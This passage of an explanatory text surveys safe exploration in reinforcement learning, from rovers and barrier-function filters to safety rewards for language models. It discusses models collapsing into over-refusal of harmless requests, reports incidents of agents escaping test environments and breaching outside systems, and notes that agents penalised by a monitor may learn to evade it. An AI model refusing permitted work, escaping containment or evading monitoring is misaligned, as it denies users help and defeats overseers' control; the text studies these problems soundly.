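5. Among the safe cells that border on possibly safe ground, the rover drives to the one it is least certain about, takes a measurement and repeats the process. When its uncertainty is low enough throughout the safe set, it stops enlarging the set and starts collecting reward.

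The fourth step matters because a rover can get stuck on safe ground. It may drop off a low ledge onto flat ground, for example, and be unable to climb back. Skalse and Abate showed that no ordinary reward can express, in every environment, the norm of always being able to return. Here the program checks directly whether the rover can return, which is possible only because the outcome of every move is known.

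The margin of error shrinks with experience, but not to zero. With the settings from Murali and colleagues' first experiment, which used a grid of 400 cells, their formula gives a margin of 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after a hundred measurements nearby. The margin never falls below 0.08, because the average includes neighbouring cells whose safety differs.

Earlier methods estimated safety with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a smooth function and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Updating the weighted average takes the same time however much data the rover already has. In a simulation on real Martian terrain, where a sixth of the cells were too steep, the new method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while an older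 method took 10.73 seconds and had one. The new method's policy also earned a higher mean reward, 0.98 compared with 0.57.

Murali and colleagues attribute the higher reward to a safe set nearly three times as large, but they report its size as 1,979 cells, which can't be right for a grid of 1,600. They acknowledge that their method enlarges the set more cautiously and needs more measurements.

### A safe region that the robot never enters

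A cautious safety test can keep an agent out of areas that are in fact safe. Suppose a robot starts in column 1 of the grid below and the reward is in column 5. The numbers are the true safety values, and any value below 0 is unsafe. The robot measures these values exactly, and the designer has told it that they change by at most 1 from one cell to the next.

| | Column 1 (start) | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 (reward) |
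|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Middle row | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Bottom row | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The robot measures 1.5 in column 1, so column 2 must be at least 0.5 and passes the test. It measures 1.0 or more in column 2, so column 3 must be at least 0 and also passes. The highest value it measures in column 3 is 0.7, so column 4 could be as low as −0.3 and fails. The robot therefore stays in 9 of the 15 cells permanently.

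All 15 cells are safe, but every path to the reward crosses column 4, and the agent can't learn anything new about that column from further measurements in the first three. A bigger reward wouldn't help, because the test doesn't depend on the reward. An agent that explored under a penalty instead could end up crossing column 4 by chance.

The robot can't reach the reward because the designer's L is larger than this grid requires. The values here never change by more than 0.5 per cell. With L = 0.5, the value in column 4 would have to be at least 0.1, and the robot would reach the reward two moves later. But the robot can't safely infer that L = 0.5 from its own data. Although every difference it has measured is 0.5 or less, a cliff could still begin in column 4.

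Yang and colleagues generalize this into an account of how far safe exploration can go. Their safe set, which they call a feasible zone, consists of states and actions from which the agent can stay within its limits forever. A more accurate model enlarges the zone because the agent has to guard against fewer possible outcomes, and a larger zone supplies data for a more accurate model. Their algorithm alternates between enlarging the zone and refining the model until neither improves, a point they call an equilibrium. They prove that the zone never shrinks during this process, and that it can grow only if data from inside the zone can rule out possibilities outside it, which requires some assumption like the designer's L.

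The equilibrium can be much smaller than the region that really is safe. One of their simulated tasks resembles a cart on a track, whose controller adjusts its speed and must keep both position and speed within bounds. Another is a pendulum. In both, the agent knew the exact effect of its actions in a small area around the resting point:

| Task | Setting | Share of the truly safe zone recovered |
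|---|---|---|
| Cart | Correct L of 1.73 | 100% |
| Cart | L of 1.90 (10% too high) | 100% |
| Cart | L of 2.00 (16% too high) | 1.08% |
| Cart | Exact knowledge only at the resting point | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | Default settings | 52% |
| Pendulum | Larger area of exact knowledge | 63% |

The agent committed no violations in these tests. The sudden drop between 1.90 and 2.00 shows how sensitive the results are to a number that designers usually have to guess. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent can make progress. They warn against going below the true value, because the guarantee then no longer holds, but a designer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop lowering it.

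They also can't say whether the missing half of the pendulum's zone is unreachable in principle. No efficient method is known for ruling out possibilities completely, so their program uses a shortcut, which may have left some of the zone unexplored.

### Action filters and barrier functions

An action filter needs a test that tells it which of the policy's proposals to replace. Engineers often build this test from a control barrier function, a formula B that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter executes the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

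B(s′) ≥ (1 − α) · B(s)

where s′ is the next state and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the remaining distance to the edge the robot may use up in one step.

Suppose B is the distance to a standing pedestrian minus 1 metre, and α is 0.2. At 6 metres B is 5, so it must be at least 4 after the next step. If the policy proposes to move 3 metres closer, the filter cuts this to 1 metre. The next two steps may be at most 0.8 and 0.64 metres, so the robot slows down and never comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian.

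A robot that can't stop at once needs a barrier that also subtracts its braking distance. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second each second, the braking distance is 2 metres, so B at 6 metres is 3 instead of 5. The engineer has to know how the robot moves, because the barrier doesn't guarantee safety if it assumes stronger brakes than the robot has.

Yang and colleagues note that hand-designed filters are usually too restrictive, so they can exclude good routes. A filter also only blocks actions, so it doesn't send the robot to places where a measurement would enlarge the safe set.

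Two designs from 2025 use filters differently. Guardian uses one component to explore for reward and another to keep the agent within the rules. CBF-RL trains the policy with a filter so that the policy can later run without one.

Suppose the policy proposes 3 metres, the filter reduces this to 1 metre, and the trip goes well. If the training program credits the proposal with that success, the policy will keep proposing 3 metres, and the robot will be safe only while the filter stays on. The filter can be removed safely only after training changes what the policy proposes. One way to do this is to subtract the size of each correction from the reward, so that proposing 3 metres loses 2 points and proposing 1 metre loses none. The agent receives this penalty for a proposal rather than a collision, so it can learn from it without hurting anyone.

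Keeping the filter after training preserves whatever guarantee the barrier gives, but its sensors and calculations must run for as long as the robot operates. A policy that runs without the filter is simpler and may move more smoothly because nothing interrupts it, but its safety then depends on what it learned in training. It has trained only in situations the filter allowed, so its behaviour after a shove or a sensor fault is hard to predict, and an evaluator has to count violations with the filter switched off.

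### Starting from a safe policy

The rover's method tests cells one at a time, which is impractical for a robot with many joints or a camera. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) applies the same idea to whole policies. The designer supplies at least one policy whose expected cost is within the budget. The agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and estimates how uncertain that model is in each situation. The agent may use a new policy only if it would stay within the budget under the worst model that still fits the data.

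Training has two phases. In the first, the agent ignores its task and chooses permitted policies that lead to situations where the model is most uncertain. This exploration enlarges the set of permitted policies, and in the second phase the agent looks for the one with the highest return. A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, every policy used during training stays within the budget if the environment responds smoothly to actions and the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

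In two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration. A variant that ignored the model's uncertainty and a method that explored without regard to safety both incurred costs, but they ended with higher returns than ActSafe.

For robots that steer by camera, As and colleagues needed neural networks. Because these networks start untrained, they let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated its safety limits far less than the comparison methods did, and its return was slightly below that of the strongest one. The warm-up supplied less than 5% of the data, but on a real robot the first accidents would happen during it. As and colleagues describe it as taking place under supervision.

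Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace the warm-up with a cautious policy that the designer has already trained in a simulator or on existing records. Their method, SOOPER, hands control to this prior policy whenever continuing might break the budget. At step t it adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come if the agent takes its proposed action a and the prior policy handles everything afterwards:

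cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

where d is the budget. If the sum reaches d, the prior policy takes over at once.

Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2, and the forecast cost of a shortcut is 4. The total of 6 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. The forecast includes a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent gathers data. Once the forecast drops to 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the agent may try the shortcut.

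The agent practises in its own learned model, where it can break limits without consequences. A practice run ends whenever the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the return that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid a takeover only if doing so would yield a higher return. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations makes it explore while it learns the task, so SOOPER needs no separate task-free exploration phase. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total return lost during training grows more slowly than the number of episodes, whereas ActSafe's guarantee covers only the return of its final policy.

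On five simulated tasks, with a prior policy from a simulator with slightly wrong physics, SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training. On each task, its return was about as high as, or higher than, that of any competing method that also stayed within the limits. In five runs on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER learned to earn roughly twice the reward of its prior policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit.

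Staying within the limit is a weaker guarantee here than for the rover, because SOOPER limits the expected total cost of an episode. With a budget above zero, the car may hit a tyre now and then. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work, along with agents that aren't reset to the start after each episode. Their proof also assumes that the prior policy is safe under every model the designer considers plausible. If the real car slides more than any of those models allows, the proof doesn't apply.

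### What strict limits cost

An agent needs more data to guarantee that it never exceeds a limit than to come close to it. How much more depends on the slack, the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve.

Suppose an agent mixes two actions. One earns 10 and causes harm 90% of the time, while the other earns 4 and causes harm 10% of the time. The agent may cause harm at most 50% of the time on average, so the best permitted policy uses each action half the time and earns 7 on average. The agent can estimate how often any mixture causes harm to within one percentage point.

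A designer who tolerates a small excess can accept every mixture whose estimate is at most 0.51. The best permitted policy will always pass, so the agent earns at least 7, and the true average is at most 0.52. A strict designer must reject any estimate above 0.49. The agent may then end up with a mixture whose true average is only 0.48, which earns 6.85.

Now suppose the two actions cause harm 54% and 46% of the time, so that the slack is 0.04 instead of 0.4. The tolerant designer still gets at least 7 with the same precision. For the strict designer, staying 0.02 below the limit now lowers the return by 1.5, half of what the agent could gain over always choosing the safer action. To keep the loss at 0.15, the agent must estimate harm to within 0.001. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so with a tenth of the slack, the agent needs a hundred times as many. With no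 slack, no estimate with a margin of error could show that a policy is within the limit.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári derived general bounds for both cases in 2022. Results of this type, as noted by As and colleagues, don't require the agent to be safe while it collects samples. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that adding this requirement increases the number of samples needed.

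Their agent never sees a reward or a cost. It learns from people's yes-or-no judgements, and every policy that produces material for these people, including slight variations made only for comparison, must meet all the limits. The training program maximises

expected helpfulness + η · Σ log(margin)

where each margin is the distance from one limit. The pressure away from a limit is proportional to η divided by the margin, so with η = 0.1 it rises from 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 to 10 at a margin of 0.01. The program also keeps each update small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half. All this requires a starting policy that meets every limit with room to spare.

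Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method stays within the limits throughout training. The number of trial runs needed to come within ε of the best permitted policy grows with 1/ε⁶, and the number of human judgements grows with 1/ε⁸. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as many runs and 256 times as many judgements. In the two-action example, halving the permitted loss only quadrupled the number of samples.

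Each additional norm also weakens the guarantee. The proof guarantees a margin of at least η times a constant, and that constant is at most 0.083 with one limit and at most about 0.00001 with three. The judgements have to be correspondingly more precise, so a method that can provably respect one norm while learning may be impractical for a whole code of conduct.

In practice the method needed much less data than the proof requires. Chen and colleagues tested it with simulated judges on a small language model that had only eight adjustable numbers. No version of the model broke the limit during training, while 43.5% of the versions produced by a second method, which resembles a Lagrange multiplier, did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the safe method and to 2.94 with the second. The second method's versions that met the limit averaged 2.86, so a developer who can train in private and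 pick a compliant version afterwards may prefer it. Safety during training is worth the lost helpfulness when people see or use the intermediate versions.

### Who supplies the safe start

Critics can object that these methods shift the specification problem rather than solve it. Instead of choosing a penalty, someone must supply a safe starting point, a test of safety and a figure for how quickly safety can change. A mistake in any of these can invalidate the proof, and the methods don't protect norms that the test leaves out. For example, a robot whose barrier measures its distance from pedestrians can explore within proven limits and still block a wheelchair ramp.

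Moving the problem can still help if the new questions are easier to answer, as they often are for collisions. A parked robot hurts nobody, a sensor can measure distance immediately, and conditions half a metre away are usually similar to those at the robot's current position. An inspector can also test a starting policy before any learning begins, whereas the effect of a penalty becomes clear only after training.

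This approach is harder to apply to fairness than to physical safety. A bank that refuses all applicants treats North and South equally, but that isn't a safe starting point for people who need loans. The bank's present practice may not be safe either, since it may be what needs correcting. Whether a refusal was unjust may depend on whether the applicant would have repaid, which nobody observes. Small changes can also have large effects. Raising the income requirement by one euro could exclude most of South if many people there earn exactly the old minimum. While a rover can drive back to its starting cells, a family that lost its house because of a refused loan can't return to its earlier position.

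One fairness rule does fit the pattern. Joseph and colleagues' agent starts safely, because choosing at random favours nobody, and it uses its confidence intervals to test safety. The designer doesn't have to guess how quickly safety changes. But only people who accept the rule would consider the start safe, and learning within the rule can be extremely slow, as in the 30-state chain.

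## Safety rewards in the training of language models

A language model in training can explore more freely than a rover or a bank, because nobody gets hurt if it writes instructions for a bomb and only a grading program reads them. Developers can therefore let the model produce harmful answers and penalise them afterwards, as they do with simulated robots. However, the model can always avoid the penalty by refusing to answer.

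### Sampling answers and scoring them

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It explores by sampling from those probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely token, so the same request can produce different answers. Sampling also varies the steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers, and the commands and searches of an agent with tools.

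A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), relies on this variety. It samples a group of answers to one request, often eight, scores them and calculates for each answer i

A_i = (score of answer i − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that request. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question about kitchen knives 95% of the time. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one real answer is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If the model refuses 99.9% of the time, the chance is only 0.8%, so the model will rarely produce a real answer that training could make more likely.

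Developers can build safety into the reward score in several ways. Many use a reward model, a second network that learns from people's judgements to predict how good an answer is. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a 2023 method, trains a separate cost model for harm and uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance helpfulness against harm. Developers can also write rules for a grading model to apply. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes guidelines for each harmful request, listing the harmful content an answer might contain and the safe advice it could offer instead.

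Most methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities differ from the original ones. In theory, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is the Boltzmann rule with each answer also weighted by its probability under the starting model. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmless request 90% of the time, and a real answer scores 0.6 more than a refusal. The trained model will answer 17% of the time at β = 1 and 69% of the time at β = 0.2. The term preserves the starting model's behavior, good or bad, so it can slow a shift toward refusal but can also keep a model refusing when it should answer. If the starting model never gives a certain answer, no reward can make the trained model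 give it.

### How refusing everything becomes the best policy

Suppose half of all requests are harmful. A response earns 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise, and a refusal is always safe. The designer can add a bonus of 0.2 for a helpful answer to a harmless request, and a penalty for refusing one:

| Policy | Safety only | With the bonus | With the bonus and a penalty of 0.3 | With the bonus and a penalty of 1 |
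|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Answers everything | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judges four requests in five correctly | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Judges every request correctly | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

If the reward measures only safety, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, even if harmless requests are added to the training data.

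The bonus makes perfect judgement the best policy, but a model that is still learning may not reach it. If it misjudges one request in five, it earns 0.98, less than it would by refusing everything. It may therefore stop answering before it has learned to tell the requests apart, much as the robot at the workshop door never learned to go in more often. A penalty of 0.3 removes the incentive to refuse everything, because the imperfect model then earns more than one that always refuses.

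The weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.3 come from *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, in which Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train models that interpret images together with text. They mention that in early experiments, when the weights for safety and over-refusal were about equal, the model "oscillated between over-refusal and unsafe compliance", but they give no data for this. In the last column of the table, refusing everything earns 0.50 and answering everything earns 0.60, so a few more harmful requests in a batch, or a few errors by the judge, could reverse their order. This may explain the oscillation, but even moderately good judgement earns much more than either, so it doesn't explain why the model failed to settle on that.

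The weights also determine how certain a model should be before it refuses. If a request is harmful with probability q, the expected reward is 1.2 · (1 − q) for answering and 1 − w · (1 − q) for refusing, where w is the penalty for over-refusal. With no penalty, the model should answer only if q is below 17%. The threshold rises to 33% at w = 0.3 and to 55% at w = 1. An over-refusal penalty as large as the safety reward therefore favours answering some requests that are probably harmful.

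### Harmless requests with their own reward

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, saw a model collapse into refusal in their early experiments. They were training a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on harmful requests alone. A moderation program rated each answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and harassment, and the safety reward was

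r_s = 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and 1 − the highest rating otherwise

Under this reward, a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail can get the maximum reward by apologising, leaving the answer blank or remarking that cocktails are sweet. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model also refused harmless requests.

The proposed remedy, TARS, begins with brief supervised training on about 3,600 examples of reasoning from a larger model. The model then goes through reinforcement learning on 2,000 requests, some harmful, some ordinary and some that only sound dangerous. The safety reward is used to score answers to harmful requests. For all other requests, a general reward model scores how well the answer does what the user asked, so refusing earns little. The harmful requests therefore have to be identified in advance, and whoever sorts them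 makes the moral judgement that the model will learn.

Kim and colleagues used TARS to train versions of a model on data with between 10% and 90% harmful requests. Models trained on a higher share were safer, but refused more harmless requests and reasoned more briefly. The researchers tested the models on 400 kinds of harmful behaviour under four methods of attack, and on harmless questions that sound harmful. TARS balanced resisting attacks and answering harmless questions better than supervised training, training on ranked pairs of answers, or reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Including harmless requests that sound dangerous in the training data reduced refusals without making the models less safe.

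In one comparison, Kim and colleagues ran the supervised stage for twice as many passes at about three times the learning rate. The model then gave less varied answers, and later reinforcement learning reached a narrower range of trade-offs. They conclude that the heavier training limited exploration. That is plausible, although the heavier training also changed what the model had learned from the examples.

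Sun and colleagues measured how much safety a model gives up when developers reward it for answering harmless requests. On those requests, their reward favours reasoning that checks for malicious intent, finds none and leads to a useful answer. They tested it on a model with seven billion parameters:

| Model | Refusals of harmless requests | Safety score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
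| SAVeR² without rewards on harmless requests | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with rewards on harmless requests | 22.3% | 96.1 |

The extra reward more than halved the refusals of harmless requests and lowered the safety score by about three points. The model still refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as it had before safety training. The test sets consist of requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

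### Asking before answering

A model that can't tell whether a request is harmful can also ask the user to clarify. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a user sends a photo of bleach and an acid toilet cleaner and asks for help following the instructions on the labels. Each product is safe by itself, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. The model asks whether the user means to use one product or both.

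Their reward subtracts only 0.025 for asking one question. With the same weights as before, asking earns a higher reward than answering or refusing whenever the chance of harm is between 2.5% and 95%, provided the reply resolves the uncertainty. A larger deduction would narrow that range. Cai and colleagues found that rewards from earlier work on conversational models penalised extra turns and so discouraged questions where they mattered.

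The model also has to recognise when to ask a question. To decide this, Cai and colleagues combine the model's uncertainty about its next reasoning step with a predicted risk of harm. When they used uncertainty alone, the model asked about two questions per successful dialogue and still gave harmful answers in 31% of the dialogues with ill-intentioned users. With both signals, it asked 0.6 questions per successful dialogue and gave harmful answers in 16% of the dialogues with ill-intentioned users. Exploring wherever the model is uncertain therefore works poorly here, because many uncertain choices are harmless and the model makes some dangerous ones with confidence. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that, at their default settings, a step the model is completely sure of can't trigger a question, however dangerous it is.

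A version trained without the penalty for over-refusal refused 33.5% of the harmless requests in a separate test, compared with 19.7% for the full method. It also gave slightly more harmful answers, so the penalty did not reduce safety in this experiment. But in the training dialogues, users with dangerous intentions admit them when the model asks. Real users can lie, so the method protects people from accidents better than from deliberate misuse.

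### What safety training does to reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. Sun and colleagues define it as

T = max(0, J_before − J_after)

where J is the model's performance on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates sample responses, with reinforcement learning on the same requests. They measured safety with AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and reasoning with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

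| Model and training | Safety (AttaQ, 0 to 1) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | 0.37 | 49.24 | 46.30 |
| Supervised | 0.76 | 47.54 | 46.88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 49.68 | 49.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.73 | 59.53 | 74.22 |
| Supervised | 0.78 | 59.79 | 74.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 58.33 | 75.16 |

Supervised training lowered the DeepSeek model's score on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond by 1.70 points, while reinforcement learning did not lower it. Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning better. But on Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning lowered the score by 1.20 points and supervised training did not lower it. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so 1.70 points amounts to three or four of them, and Jia and colleagues report no margins of error for the comparison.

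The choice of supervised examples had a much larger effect. Training Qwen3-8B on another safety dataset, R2D-R1, cut its science score to 51.83 and its mathematics score to 60.05. Safety training can therefore reduce a model's other abilities, a loss known as the safety tax, but these results don't establish that reinforcement learning avoids it. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. Its second safety test counts refusals as safe, so a model could score higher by refusing more requests.

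Jia and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the models' exploration. They took reasoning by the original DeepSeek model and measured how uncertain each version was at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", where a line of reasoning may change direction. The measure is entropy in bits:

| Version | Unsafe requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
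| Supervised | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

An entropy of 3.12 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 8.7 tokens, and 2.73 bits to choosing evenly among about 6.6. Jia and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning suppresses exploration only where it is dangerous, whereas supervised training also narrows useful exploration.

The entropy figures fit this account, but the test scores support it less well. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the supervised model had lower entropy than the original but scored slightly higher. Accuracy fell on the science questions, where Jia and colleagues did not measure entropy. Low entropy also shows only that a model is certain of its answer, which may be wrong. A model that had learned to refuse everything that sounds dangerous would also show low entropy on unsafe requests.

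Sun and colleagues try to prevent the tax by adjusting updates during training. The training program works out which change to the model's parameters would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change. For example, if better reasoning requires a move to the east and better safety a move to the north-west, the program keeps only the northward part of the safety change.

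The paper proves that, with this method, the safety part of an update does not harm performance on the kinds of reasoning tasks used in training, apart from errors that shrink with the square of the step size. On the seven-billion-parameter model, the average over five tests of general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, but a coding score fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Of the three distilled models tested, the smallest and largest improved slightly on average. The method thus keeps the loss of ability small but does not fully eliminate it, as the paper claims it does.

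### Reasoning about harm before a safe answer

Jia and colleagues treat a model that stops exploring on unsafe requests as a success. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, take almost the opposite view. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful requests and found that the models' reasoning rarely considered anything harmful. When it did, the answers tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that the reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made. A model that never thinks through how a request could be dangerous can't tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, so it refuses both.

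A model can evidently learn when to refuse without learning to explain what is dangerous. Sun and colleagues trained a model with a single reward based on whether the whole response was safe. In one test, it gave safe answers to 98.75% of harmful requests, but its reasoning met the test's safety standard in only 27.25% of cases. With separate rewards for the reasoning, the answer and the agreement between them, 98.88% of answers were safe and the reasoning met the standard in 77.92% of cases.

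Kim and Kumar reward opposite qualities in the two parts of a response to a harmful request:

- reasoning: r_h = the highest moderation rating of the reasoning, capped at 0.3
- answer: r_s = 1 − the highest moderation rating of the answer

The model receives the highest reward when it explores how to do harm and then refuses or gives a safe answer. For harmless requests, it receives a separate reward for helpfulness.

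Rewarding the whole response with the sum of r_h and r_s didn't work. The answers soon became as safe as they could be, so the reasoning reward dominated. The reasoning grew more and more harmful, even on harmless requests, where the answers also became less helpful. When the researchers trained only on responses whose answers were not yet fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, because in the starting model safe answers usually follow safe reasoning.

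Summing the reasoning and answer rewards hides which part of a response deserves credit. Suppose one response has a reasoning reward of 0.3 and an answer reward of 0.7, and another has 0 and 1. Both sums are 1, so GRPO treats the responses as equally good. Kim and Kumar's final method, SEAR, compares reasoning only with other reasoning in the group and answers only with other answers. It can then reinforce the reasoning of the first response and the answer of the second.

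Kim and Kumar scored each model by the quadratic mean, √((a² + b²)/2), of the share of attacks it resisted (a) and the share of harmless requests it answered (b). SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the summed reward and 0.892 for a reward on the answer alone. This measure is lenient towards one-sided models. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, compared with 0 under the harmonic mean, which Sun and colleagues use. Training was unstable enough that Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four runs to produce each final model.

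SEAR was also harder to manipulate. In one attack, the attacker starts the model's reasoning with a few harmful sentences. Under this attack, SEAR's answers scored 0.901 and 0.815 for safety on two sets of harmful requests, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the model rewarded on the answer alone. Training a model to return from harmful reasoning to a safe answer seems to help when someone else supplies the harmful reasoning.

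Sun and colleagues would object to the method itself, because they define a safe model as one whose reasoning contains no malicious content, and they reward models for meeting that definition. The disagreement largely depends on who can read the reasoning. If only the developer can, harmful reasoning does no more damage than a crash in a simulator. But anyone who runs an open model can read everything it writes. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the model works through the first steps of a blackmail plan before it refuses, and a blackmailer could use those steps as easily as a harmful answer. Kim and Kumar suggest that some other form of exploration may reduce over-refusal better than pursuing the most harmful path.

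### Rewarding traits instead of single answers

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, all at OpenAI, rewarded general traits such as honesty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare. They used a language model to write conversations that test 15 traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, with criteria for grading each response.

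Many of the conversations call for something between compliance and refusal. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a software update while most of the robots are working. The criteria favour the least risky plan that could still work, such as updating a few idle robots and preparing to undo the change. Plainly refusing or updating every robot at once would fail most of the criteria.

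Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One received only standard training data, while the other received 95% standard data and 5% conversations about traits. On new conversations of the same kind, the average trait score was 0.607 for the second model and 0.406 for the first.

They also ran 53 evaluations that other researchers or other OpenAI teams had built for different purposes. The model with trait training did better on 44, with statistically significant improvements on 30, and did significantly worse on three. Its average lead over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The gains covered deception, reward hacking in code and the MACHIAVELLI games.

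Two further experiments tested whether the gains came merely from similar subject matter. When the trait conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health. It also improved on health evaluations when the conversations excluded health and science. This is good evidence that the training transfers between subjects. The evidence that good behaviour reflects one underlying quality is weaker, because scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of about 0.11 across OpenAI's models, which is low but more than chance would produce.

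OpenAI's researchers chose the traits, trained the models and ran the evaluations, some of which are internal to the company. An outside group would have to repeat the work to confirm the result. The researchers also report that the trained model was harder to corrupt with further training on bad medical advice. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so they acknowledge that the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits.

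Jagadeesh and colleagues say that society should help decide which values AI systems should have, and they do not claim that their list settles the question. A developer who rewards fairness in this way still has to state what counts as a fair response in every conversation.

### When the sampled actions are real

Sampling can cause harm once the model can use tools. An agent then explores by running commands or sending requests over the internet, and a low score afterwards doesn't undo these actions.

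In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents in training or under evaluation had reached systems outside their test environments. Some had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused parts of their training. Several of the incidents happened during evaluations, when the agents were no longer learning, so not all of the damage was learning-time harm. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate alignment training, containment and monitoring together before the largest training runs continue. Alignment training means training the model to behave as intended, using rewards like those described above. Containment limits what the agent can reach, and monitoring means watching for violations so that someone can stop the run.

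A developer might want to combine penalties, containment and monitoring, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in one episode out of 10,000. Over 100,000 episodes, it makes ten attempts on average, and a penalty can prevent only the later ones. If containment stops 99% of attempts, the expected number of escapes falls from 10 to 0.1. If monitoring also stops 90% of those escapes before they do damage, the expected number of damaging escapes is 0.01.

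Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and an agent skilled enough to get past containment may also be harder to monitor. Training can make this worse, because an agent penalised for whatever the monitor reports may learn to evade the monitor. As with other detectors, the remedy is a second monitor whose reports don't affect the reward. Since the agent isn't trained on those reports, people have to investigate each one and correct the cause.
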